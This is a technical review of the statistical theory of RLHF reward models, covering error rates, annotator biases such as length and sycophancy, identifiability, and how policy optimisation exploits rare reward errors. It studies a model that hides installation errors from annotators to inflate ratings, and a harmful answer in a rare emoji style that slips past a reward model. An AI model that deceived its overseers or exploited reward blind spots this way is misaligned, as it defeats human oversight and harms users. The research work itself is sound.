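Luo and colleagues work with a finite set of possible responses, the same for every prompt. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry model, its Gaussian variant and models that allow ties. To remove the free constant for each prompt, they require the rewards of all its responses to sum to zero.

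Their estimate r̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimator, the network that makes the observed choices most probable. Write l̂(r) for the average log-probability that a reward function r gives to the N choices in the data, and l(r) for its expected value on fresh data. Then

l(r*) − l(r̂) ≤ 2 · sup |l(r) − l̂(r)| + inf [l(r*) − l(r)],

where the supremum and infimum run over all networks in the class. The supremum is the stochastic error, the most that performance on the sample can misrepresent performance on fresh data. The infimum is the approximation error. There is no optimisation error, because the theorem assumes that training finds the exact maximum.

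To balance the two errors, Luo and colleagues hold the width fixed as the data grow and let the depth increase in proportion to a number M, leaving aside logarithms. The approximation error is then about M^(−2s/d) and the stochastic error about M/√N. They balance at M = N^(d/(2d+4s)), where both are of order

N^(−s/(d+2s)).

The squared error of the reward, averaged over prompts and summed over responses, has a bound of the same order. But deriving this bound from the likelihood requires a condition on which pairs the annotators compare.

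### The comparison graph

The comparisons form a graph, with a point for each response and a line between every two that annotators have compared. Pairs compared more often have lines with more weight. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, λ₂, measures how well connected the graph is, and it is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces. The bound on squared error contains a factor of 1/λ₂, so Luo and colleagues assume that λ₂ stays above some positive constant.

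They give an example with four responses, A to D. Suppose annotators compare A with B 500 times, B with C 500 times, and C with D once. Then λ₂ is about 0.0013, compared with 0.67 if they compared all six pairs equally often. The estimate can predict almost every comparison in such a dataset and still contain almost no information about D. If it overrates D, the plug-in policy will choose D. More comparisons of A with B and B with C would not help, because 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

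The shape of the comparison graph also affects 1/λ₂. With 100 responses, comparing all pairs equally often gives about 50, and comparing every response with one common reference gives 99. Comparing only neighbours in a chain gives about 100,000, because errors accumulate along the chain. How well the data connect the responses is the comparison version of coverage, whereas the condition of Bhatia and colleagues concerned which directions of the reward the learner had queried.

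### Why the bound is slower than the classical rate

The classical squared error falls as N^(−2s/(2s+d)), with an exponent twice that in the bound of Luo and colleagues. The difference comes from their proof. They bound the stochastic error for the worst network in the class with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of a random quantity but not its variance. But a network close to r* gives nearly the same probability as r* to every choice, so sampling noise has little effect on the difference between their likelihoods. They also let the approximation error grow in proportion to a network's distance from r*, although near the maximum the likelihood falls in proportion to the square of that distance.

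An analysis that used both facts would replace M/√N with M²/N and M^(−2s/d) with M^(−4s/d). The two new terms balance at the same M as before and give the classical rate.

*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that comparisons do not force a slower rate. In its model, each competitor's score is a fixed ability plus a smooth function of the competitor's circumstances, such as a tennis player's age. A deep network trained on comparisons estimates the function. The network's squared error falls at the classical rate, plus a term for the number of abilities to be estimated, and this matches Stone's lower bound.

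### The margin condition

A reward model can have the wrong values and still pick the best response if the best response is far enough ahead. Luo and colleagues express this with a margin condition. For any t below one half, the share of prompts on which the best response beats some rival with a probability of at most 1/2 + t must be no more than a constant times

t^(α/(1−α)).

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value means fewer near-ties. If the best response's chance of winning is spread evenly from 50% to 100% across prompts, it is below 55% on a tenth of them and below 52.5% on a twentieth, which corresponds to α = 1/2. With α = 0.8, halving t would cut the share of near-ties by a factor of 16.

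Write Δ² for the squared error of the reward. The theorem says that regret is at most a constant times

(Δ²)^(1/(3−2α)).

The power is 1/3 without a margin condition and approaches 1 as α approaches 1. To prove this, Luo and colleagues pick a threshold η and split the prompts by the gap between the best response and the runner-up. Where the gap is below η, mistakes lose little reward, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare, so together they contribute about η^(1/(1−α)). Where the gap is above η, a mistake requires an error of at least η. Such errors occur on at most about Δ²/η² of the prompts, and they assume that each one loses the full range of the reward. Choosing η to balance the two contributions gives the stated power.

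That last assumption makes the bound looser than necessary. A wrong choice loses at most the sum of the reward model's errors on the two responses. Using this fact replaces Δ²/η² with about Δ²/η, and the power becomes 1/(2−α). Without any margin condition, the power is 1/2, which is better than the theorem's 1/3. The theorem improves on this margin-free bound only when α is above 1/2.

Luo and colleagues take their result as a reason to collect clear preferences and perhaps to filter out ambiguous pairs. However, the condition concerns the prompts on which the policy will be judged, and near-ties will still occur there even if they are removed from the training data. Filtering also discards the pairs most informative about the size of reward gaps, since the bound on squared error contains the same factor of 1/(p(1 − p)) as the theorem of Sun and colleagues.

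### How much data the bounds require

The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve each bound when s = 2 and d = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. The right-hand column combines the classical rate with the power 1/(2−α).

| Bound to halve | Luo and colleagues | Classical rate, tighter conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2^12 (4,096) | 2^6 (64) |
| Regret, no margin condition | 2^36 (69 billion) | 2^12 (4,096) |
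| Regret, α = 0.5 | 2^24 (17 million) | 2^9 (512) |
| Regret, α close to 1 | 2^12 (4,096) | 2^6 (64) |

Better proofs therefore make a large difference when d is 20 but no practical difference at the scale of a language model. With d = 4,096, a common width for a language model's hidden state, halving the squared-error bound takes 2^2050 times as much data, or 2^1025 times as much at the classical rate. Only extra structure, such as a low intrinsic dimension, could reduce these numbers. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses the extreme case of such structure, in which the reward depends on a single hidden direction.

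Bounds that count parameters instead of relying on smoothness avoid these exponents. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that bounds based on the complexity of the function class can't be computed when that complexity is unknown. They instead bound the error in the network's weights, and their bound falls as √(k/n) for k weights and n comparisons. It assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true reward exactly, and that the comparisons carry information about every direction in the space of weights. Each comparison supplies only one direction, so a reward model with a billion weights needs at least a billion comparisons before the theorem applies.

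### The experiments

Luo and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data with ten inputs, drawn uniformly from a cube, and two responses. The true reward of one response was a sine wave applied to a weighted sum of transformed inputs, and the other response had the opposite reward. They trained networks on 16,384 comparisons, with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13, and repeated each setting 50 times. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose once they became too large. Many sizes came close to the lowest regret, so a developer would not have to know how smooth the reward is to choose a reasonable network. The pattern was the same for two other reward functions.

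This agrees with the predicted trade-off between approximation and stochastic error, but it does not test the rate, because every run used the same number of training comparisons. The networks were also very different from those in the theorem. For s = 2, ten inputs and 16,384 comparisons, the theorem specifies a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep. The true reward varied only with a single weighted sum, so it was much simpler than the hardest function of ten inputs, which the bound must cover.

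In a further experiment, they made 10% to 80% of the training pairs ambiguous by replacing the true probability of winning with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, then tested the trained network on clean data. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous pairs and varied more from run to run. The replacement probabilities favoured neither response on average, so they weakened the signal without reversing it. More data would eventually make up for these labels. The experiment therefore tests random noise, the kind of error that the statistical view handles best.

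### Rewards with local detail

The theory so far treats the reward as equally smooth everywhere. *Inference-time Alignment with Rewards in Besov Spaces* (ICML 2026) allows the smoothness to vary. A Besov space can contain functions that change slowly in most places and sharply in a few. A reward for code might behave this way if most small edits hardly matter but a few break the program.

The paper proves that neural networks outperform linear estimators on such rewards. A linear estimator, such as the kernel ridge regression used by Bhatia and colleagues, predicts with a weighted sum of the labels. The weights depend only on the inputs, so how widely each label's influence spreads is fixed without using the labels. Spreading it widely blurs the sharp features, while spreading it narrowly leaves too much noise in the smooth regions. A network can use the labels to learn where the sharp features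 are.

This is the strongest theoretical reason for replacing kernels with networks, and it also limits how far the earlier kernel results apply to networks. The same paper studies an algorithm that alternates between sampling responses from the current policy and refitting the reward model on new scores for them. It proves that this lowers regret, especially when the reward has local structure. A sharp peak in the reward may contain the best responses but very little of the original data, and repeated sampling collects new labels closer to it. These results are for numerical scores, and nobody has yet combined them with the theory of comparisons.

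### Where text departs from the assumptions

The assumption that fails most plainly for text is that the set of responses is small and fixed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses. The squared-error bound of Luo and colleagues grows with the square root of the number of responses, so it is useless at that size. Their comparison graph has no close counterpart for text either. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the graph would consist of separate pairs, with λ₂ = 0, and only the similarity of embeddings could connect them.

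Both theories also place the inputs in a cube. Luo and colleagues require them to have a continuous distribution there, but texts are discrete, and their embeddings probably fill very little of the space. That may well help, since a reward model does not need to be accurate at points that no text maps to. The embedding also has to stay fixed, but it changes when developers train the whole language model.

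The maximum-likelihood theorem requires an exact maximiser, which nobody can find for a large network. Sun and colleagues allow the fit to fall short of the maximum, but the shortfall has to shrink as the data grow. Neither theory therefore gives a guarantee for the usual practice of stopping after a single pass through the data. Both also assume that preferences can be explained by a single score per response, and a quantity called triangle-curl measures departures from this assumption.

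## The objection that human labels are systematically wrong

All the bounds in the last two sections shrink as the number of labels grows. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a difficulty that unlimited labels would not remove. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. We would then have no noise to average out and nothing left to learn about the person's behaviour, but we would still have to work out what the person wants.

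The table might show that someone keeps buying cigarettes. She may want them, or she may want to quit and keep failing. The table also contains what she would say if we asked her, but her answer is more behaviour and could also be mistaken. To infer what she wants from what she chooses, we need an error model, a description of how the two differ.

Christiano argues that this error model is the main part of the problem. A perfectly accurate model of a person repeats the person's mistakes, so a more accurate model is not necessarily a better one, as it is in most of machine learning. A system meant to do better than people has to discard some of what they do, and predictive accuracy can't be used to decide which parts. Researchers mostly use simple error models such as Bradley-Terry, which treats choices as random but more likely to favour better options. Christiano accepts that these models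 work in narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but doubts that they can work for designing a city or running a company. Comparing two short summaries is probably closer to the driving case than comparing two business plans is.

### Misspecified models of choice

Jacob Steinhardt made a similar argument in statistical terms in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, before he co-wrote the kernel framework with Bhatia and Guo. He distinguishes misspecification from overfitting, which more data can fix. His example is a straight line fitted to a curve. If the true curve is y = x² and the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and predicts 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. With data between 1 and 2, the best line has a slope of 3 and predicts 6.8. More data from either range would give a more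 precise estimate of that range's best line, but its prediction at x = 3 would still be wrong.

The problem is worse when nobody observes the quantity of interest, as with a reward. Steinhardt imagines buyers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, and a dataset that omits temperature. A model fitted to their purchases might attribute the effect of temperature to another feature that varies with it. It might also move the utilities of the drinks closer together, so that noise can explain the variation. The model could predict purchases well and still have the wrong utilities.

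In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns high confidence to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for procrastination never does. They also describe a person who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a theory with the right goal but small mistakes about the plan could easily score lower.

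Both examples involve inferring wants from behaviour over time. RLHF avoids much of this difficulty by asking annotators directly which response is better, but their answers can still be wrong in ways that do not average out.

### Converging on quality plus a length bonus

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but respond to

r̃(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b · long(x, y),

where long(x, y) is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, provide a realistic value for b. They analysed 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators in a public dataset called MultiPref. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose it with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Longer answers are sometimes better, so part of this preference may be deserved. For the example, let b = 1 and treat all of it as bias.

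If a short answer's true reward is 0.5 higher than a long one's, unbiased annotators would choose the short answer 62% of the time. The length bonus changes the perceived gap to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so biased annotators choose the short answer 38% of the time. A majority vote chooses it 20% of the time with 11 annotators and less than 1% of the time with 101. More labels reduce the standard error of the estimated gap, from about 0.2 with 100 labels to about 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate converges to −0.5, so the bias remains 1.

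The statistical theory would not reveal the mistake. If the function class contains r̃, the model is well-specified for r̃, and every rate in the last two sections applies with r̃ in place of r*. On this pair, a test on fresh labels from the same annotators would favor the learned reward, which agrees with 62% of the labels, over the true reward, which agrees with only 38%.

Policy optimisation then makes long answers more likely. Under the optimal policy, the bonus multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by e^(b/τ). For b = 1, this factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Ferrara and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on the MultiPref judgments lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens and a larger model's by 68.

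Apart from length bias, annotators can also favour responses that agree with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this bias assuming infinite data and an unrestricted reward function, which removes both estimation error and approximation error. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of annotators choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive.

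This average can favour a different response from a simple count of wins, because a few errors that annotators reject almost unanimously can outweigh a mild, widespread bias. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time on the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

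### Splitting behaviour into preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot work out a person's biases from their choices without further assumptions. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner knows the behaviour π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

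Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Three pairs are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, and everything π does is what they like least.

Also, if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a pair with the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign before acting. The same freedom exists for comparisons. If annotators choose long answer A over short answer B 73% of the time, all of these explanations fit:

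| True reward of A minus B | How annotators choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | By quality, with random noise |
| 0 | By quality plus a length bonus of 1 |
| −1 | By quality plus a length bonus of 2 |
| −1 | They tend to pick the worse answer |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, does not help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Any such program contains enough information to produce π, and the three simple pairs need only a few more instructions, so their programs are close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs also takes only a few instructions. The pair that people would consider reasonable probably needs a much longer program, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. They argue for this last step but do not prove it. They conclude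 that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

The theorem is weaker evidence against reward modelling than it may appear, because nobody proposes to learn rewards without assumptions. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the better response at least half the time on every pair, which is enough to rule out the reversed reward. But that assumption is false in the length example, and collecting more comparisons would not reveal this.

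### What comparisons leave undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what would remain unknown about a reward function even with infinite data and a correct error model. They treat two reward functions as indistinguishable if both would produce the same data. This ambiguity is harmless when both lead to the same policy.

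Their result for comparisons supports the statistical view. If people can compare any two pieces of behaviour, with Bradley-Terry noise, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. Demonstrations reveal less, because different rewards can produce the same expert behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so an expert would behave identically under either. If A's probability later rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and 1.8, and the two reward functions can lead to different behaviour.

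The result for comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise. How often annotators disagree indicates the size of a reward gap only if their mistakes become rarer at the assumed rate as the gap grows.

Suppose instead that annotators pick the worse response 10% of the time whatever the gap, and that three responses have true rewards of 10.1, 10 and 0. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry estimate converges to two equal gaps of about 1.6, while fitting the log-odds by least squares gives two gaps of about 1.5. In economics, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, likewise stress that in a misspecified model with more conditions than parameters, different estimators converge to different quantities. In that case, the choice of loss function affects what the reward model estimates as well as how quickly it learns.

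### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Annotators can also judge sensibly and still be wrong because they lack information. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a language model installs software while the annotator sees only a log, and the model can suppress error messages.

Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1, a failure with a hidden error −3, and no attempt 0. An annotator who sees nothing in the log about the installation thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure. The annotator therefore values the empty log at −0.3, which is better than −1, so training rewards the model for hiding errors. If the annotator thought the chance was above one third, training would discourage hiding errors. With infinite data, the learned reward is exactly the value annotators expect from what they see.

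The general result follows from a short calculation. Write J for a policy's average true reward and J_obs for its average reward as annotators estimate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Training maximises J_obs. If this leads to a worse policy than the truly best one, J is lower and J_obs is higher, so the left side has grown. Either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ of this kind deceptive inflation. When a policy lowers E⁻ at the cost of true reward, for example by producing long logs to prove that it did the work, they call it overjustification. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what annotators see.

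Knowing the annotators' beliefs may not be enough to correct this. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the model suppressed errors, so we can infer only an average value for the two cases from the annotators' choices. If annotators consider them equally likely and the average is 5, the values could be 5 and 5, or 10 with suppression and 0 without. A policy trained on the second pair would still hide errors. Lang and colleagues tested four small simulated cases in which standard RLHF never found the best policy. A learner that knew the annotators' beliefs found it in three, but the authors attribute one of those successes to luck.

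### Estimating the error along with the reward

Defenders of the statistical view can reply that bias can also be estimated. Ferrara and colleagues add a parameter for each annotator's bias towards an attribute that developers specify, such as length. They prove that the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases but not the average bias.

For example, three annotators might have length biases of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each bias and adding 0.5 to the true reward of every long answer leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Developers therefore cannot tell from the votes whether long answers are better or everyone overrates them, and have to decide. By default, the method aims to keep the attribute as common as it was in the reference model, and the authors describe this choice as normative.

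The method removed 81% to 95% of the effect of biases researchers had planted in artificial data. On MultiPref it removed about half of the added length, and it is unclear from the votes whether the other half was justified. It also leaves in place any bias that developers don't specify. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement with false beliefs, which requires a reliable detector of such agreement. They warn that training could exploit the detector's errors.

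Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling what annotators believe the AI did. In their theory, annotators judge behaviour by a set of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. The ambiguity disappears if annotators' beliefs vary enough across observations to separate every combination of features that can occur. The developer needs a model flexible enough to represent those beliefs, not an exact one. Lang and Forré propose building it from a large pretrained model, but leave this to future experiments.

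Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how accurate the error model has to be. They show that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so better models of annotators would give better rewards. Experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. These results give defenders a good answer to the objection when they can describe the bias, but help little with biases they have not noticed.

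### Collecting better labels

Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the average bias from a small set of judgments by unbiased annotators. This would need few labels, since 400 judgments on closely matched pairs would estimate a single bias with a standard error of about 0.1. Identifying unbiased annotators is harder, because the comparisons do not reveal who they are.

Changing who labels the responses may reduce some biases. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the prompt's writer also judges the responses, because the writer shares any misconceptions in the prompt. Using separate annotators would weaken this link, but it would not remove misconceptions that most people hold or a general liking for supportive answers.

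AI assistance can make checking easier, but it may introduce errors that annotators share. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had suggested. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors in place, which saved them work, and their attitudes towards AI affected how they responded to the suggestions. Paying the best performers more made no meaningful difference. If many annotators see the same wrong suggestion and some accept it, adding more annotators does not average out the error.

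Experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary data equally well. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another environment with rescaled rewards, and proposes active interventions to tell them apart. To test for length bias, a developer could pad an answer with empty sentences and see whether annotators prefer it. A preference for the padded answer would be strong evidence of bias, but only because the developer has already decided that padding has no value.

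### Changing the target

The quickest way to answer the objection is to define the true reward, r*, as whatever annotators choose, but low regret would then no longer mean that the policy gives good answers, which is what developers wanted the reward model for. A length bonus would be part of r*, so the convergence theorems would hold without correction.

A more useful target is the annotators' considered judgment, meaning what they would choose with full information and time to reflect. The length bonus then counts as an error if annotators would reject it on reflection. This definition assumes that reflection leads to a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. They also cite research showing that the order of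 questions affects the values people report. Where considered judgments depend on such details, the target is not a single function.

Considered judgments are also expensive, but they can be worth the price. Suppose each one costs as much as 20 quick labels, so that a developer could buy either 1,000 quick labels or 50 considered ones for the earlier pair with a true gap of 0.5. The quick labels would give a typical error of about 1, almost all from the length bonus, while the considered labels would give about 0.3, all from noise. If the length bonus were only 0.1, the quick labels would do better, with an error of about 0.12.

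## The objection that optimisation seeks out the errors

Even if annotators share no bias and a developer has collected enough labels to make the average error small, critics of the statistical view still object that this average describes the responses in the training data, while optimisation moves the policy towards whichever responses score highest. Statisticians have accepted much of this. Liu and colleagues write that what matters is the true reward lost at the response the optimiser picks. They consider how optimisation amplifies estimation error to be one of the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

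Optimisation can select for errors even when the errors have no pattern. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 responses with the same true reward, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest score will overstate the true reward by about 0.32 on average. If we add one response whose true reward is 0.2 higher and which the model scores exactly right, about 23 of the other responses will score above it on average, and the chance that it gets the highest score is about one in ten billion. The plug-in policy therefore loses 0.2 in true reward almost every time, twice the standard deviation of the errors.

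The average error also includes errors that do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. It shows that a response generally gains no probability if its score is below the initial policy's average score. So it hardly matters whether the reward model scores a bad response slightly too low or far too low, though both mistakes raise the average error.

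### Safe and unsafe data distributions

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) proved formal versions of the objection in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. In supervised learning, a low error on enough training data implies a low error on new data, provided both come from the same distribution. Policy optimisation breaks this condition because the new policy can produce responses that rarely occur in the training data. Fluri and colleagues call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low error on its training distribution but its optimal policy has high regret.

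Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses in the training data. Rescale regret so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. For an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L, D is *safe* if every reward model r̂ with

E_D[|r̂ − r*|] / range(r*) ≤ ε

leads only to optimal policies with regret below L. If even one reward model meets the error condition and leads to a regret of L or more, D is *unsafe*. The number of labels does not appear in this definition. A faster rate of learning helps only by making a smaller ε affordable.

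The definition is lenient about rare failures because regret is an average over prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and a policy answers all of those harmfully, its regret may be only about 0.001. A developer who cares about such prompts has to set L very low, which makes the conditions below harder to meet.

### How small the average error must be

The paper's first theorem is that D is safe for a small enough ε if it gives every possible response nonzero probability. As the average error goes to zero, r̂ has to approach r* on every response, so any policy that is optimal for r̂ is eventually good enough under r*.

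The trouble is how small ε has to be. The paper proves that D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · range(J)/range(r*) · min D · L.

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, and min D is the probability of the rarest response. In a one-step problem with a single prompt, γ is 0 and the two ranges are equal, so the bound simplifies to min D · L/√2. If the rarest response has probability 10⁻⁶ and the regret limit L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

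A calculation shows why better proofs would not help much. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a response's true reward is 0.1 below the best. The reward model only has to score that response 0.1 too high to put it on top. If the response has probability 10⁻⁶, this mistake adds 10⁻⁷ to the average error. The paper shows that its bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

Even if the average error fell as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, reducing it from 0.1 to 7 × 10⁻⁸ would take two trillion times as many labels. Text responses can also be far less likely than one in a million. There are 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷, and the bound requires an error below about 10⁻⁴⁸.

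### A harmful answer in a rare style

In practice, ε is whatever error the developer can achieve. Fluri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ε, D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the responses that policy produces have a total probability below ε under D. They prove this by constructing a reward model that gives those responses very high scores and is right about all others.

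The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. The training data teach the reward model to score refusals highly and harmful answers poorly. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, including different languages, and some styles will be very rare in the data. The paper's hypothetical example of a rare style replaces every space with a cat emoji.

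Suppose responses in one such style make up 0.5% of the data. If the reward model's score for each of them is off by the full range of the reward, the average error rises by only 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.01, the scores could be off by twice the full range, which is enough to put the harmful answers well above any refusal. The problem would barely show up in a test on held-out comparisons, because only about 1% of pairs would contain a response in that style.

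Adding data in the rare style helps with that style but reduces the share of the others. Suppose there are 100 bad policies and no two ever produce the same response to the same prompt. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one policy has a share of 1% or less. With a tolerance of 0.01, every possible data distribution is therefore unsafe. With a tolerance of a millionth, the same argument requires a million such policies, but twenty independent yes-or-no choices about language, spelling and layout already give more than a million styles.

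When there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the paper also describes the safe distributions exactly, by a list of linear inequalities. For example, take three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and let L be 0.5, so that only the third is unacceptable. If their shares of the data are D₁, D₂ and D₃, the data are safe when

- D₃ > ε,
- 0.1·D₁ + 0.9·D₃ > ε, and
- D₁ + 0.9·D₂ > ε.

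Each left-hand side is the average error from one way of giving the bad response the same score as the best one: raising its score to 1, moving it and the best response to 0.9, or lowering both good responses to 0. The D₃ inequality means the data must contain enough examples of the bad response, so a dataset of almost entirely good answers is unsafe. For real problems, nobody can check these inequalities because they depend on the unknown true reward.

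### Penalised training and comparisons

Developers normally penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues show that, if D covers everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true objective, a small enough ε guarantees a policy with lower regret than the reference. But for a fixed ε, D is again unsafe if it gives too little probability to the behaviour of some worst possible policy. The threshold is now ε/(1 + C), where the constant C depends on the problem and the penalty. The bad behaviour has to be rarer than it would without the penalty, because its scores must also be high enough to overcome the penalty.

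Under the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the required score grows slowly. Suppose a bad response has a true reward of 0, all other responses have a reward of 1, and the reference policy gives the bad response a probability p. The optimal penalised policy produces it half the time if its score is about

1 + τ · ln(1/p).

With τ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, the required score is 2.4. Making the response a thousand times rarer raises the required score only to 3.1, but cuts the response's contribution to the average error by a factor of nearly 800. So if training reaches the exact optimum, the penalty does not make very rare responses safe.

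The paper proves a similar result for RLHF with Bradley-Terry comparisons, in which both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and the error is measured on the predicted choices. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is unlikely enough to produce. In the example with p = 10⁻⁶, the reward model would predict that the bad response beats an ordinary one 80% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. About two pairs in a million contain the bad response, so this error raises the expected loss by only about 0.0000013. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet the condition, because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

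### A worst case over every reward model that fits

These theorems cover every reward model with a low enough average error, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the learning procedure as a black box, and they expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. They offer error-regret mismatch as a potential explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, but leave open how many observed failures it causes. They call their results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems about right, because the theorems prove that a low average error cannot rule out such a mismatch but don't establish how often it occurs.

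The optimiser may also fail to find the errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the largest overestimate available to a class of policies as a measure of capacity, not a prediction of what training will find. Policies can move far from the starting point and still avoid the regions where the reward model is wrong.

Shang and colleagues study a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. They prove that if two reward functions differ only on responses that the initial policy rarely produces, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. The longer training runs, the rarer those responses must be for the guarantee to apply. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, the policy's feature vectors have length at most 1, and the two policies must stay within one percentage point of each other. After one unit of training time, the guarantee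 covers only responses with a combined probability below about one in 2 million. After two units, it covers only those below about one in 50 billion.

Best-of-N sampling shows the same effect of limited search. With N = 500, a one-in-a-million response would turn up for about one prompt in 2,000, while a style that makes up 0.5% of the policy's responses would turn up for 92% of prompts. The most dangerous errors therefore probably affect responses that are common enough for the optimiser to find but too rare to change the average error much. Experiments on overoptimisation test how far penalties and cautious scoring contain these errors.

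### How a restricted function class changes the result

The statistical reply is that the reward models in these proofs would never be estimates in a well-chosen function class. They agree with the true reward almost everywhere and then jump on a small set of responses. A kernel space makes such jumps expensive. If every response has similarity 1 to itself, any function f in the space satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

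Suppose r̂ and r* both have norm at most 1. Rewards then lie between −1 and 1, and the error f = r̂ − r* has norm at most 2. If the emoji version of a harmful answer has a similarity of 0.99 to the plain version, the errors on the two can differ by at most 0.28, so accurate scores for plain harmful answers protect against a large error on the emoji version. But if the similarity is only 0.1, the limit is 2.7, which is more than the full range of the reward. The reply therefore works only if the kernel assigns the rare answer a high similarity to something in the data.

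The regret bound of Bhatia and colleagues holds whichever policy the optimiser picks, because they assume that the policy set lets the learner query every leading direction and that r* has norm 1 in a known space whose eigenvalues make the remaining directions unimportant. Without those queries, the bound fails in the way critics describe. The bound is consistent with the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, in which a distribution is unsafe if it lacks coverage, because Bhatia and colleagues assume that coverage.

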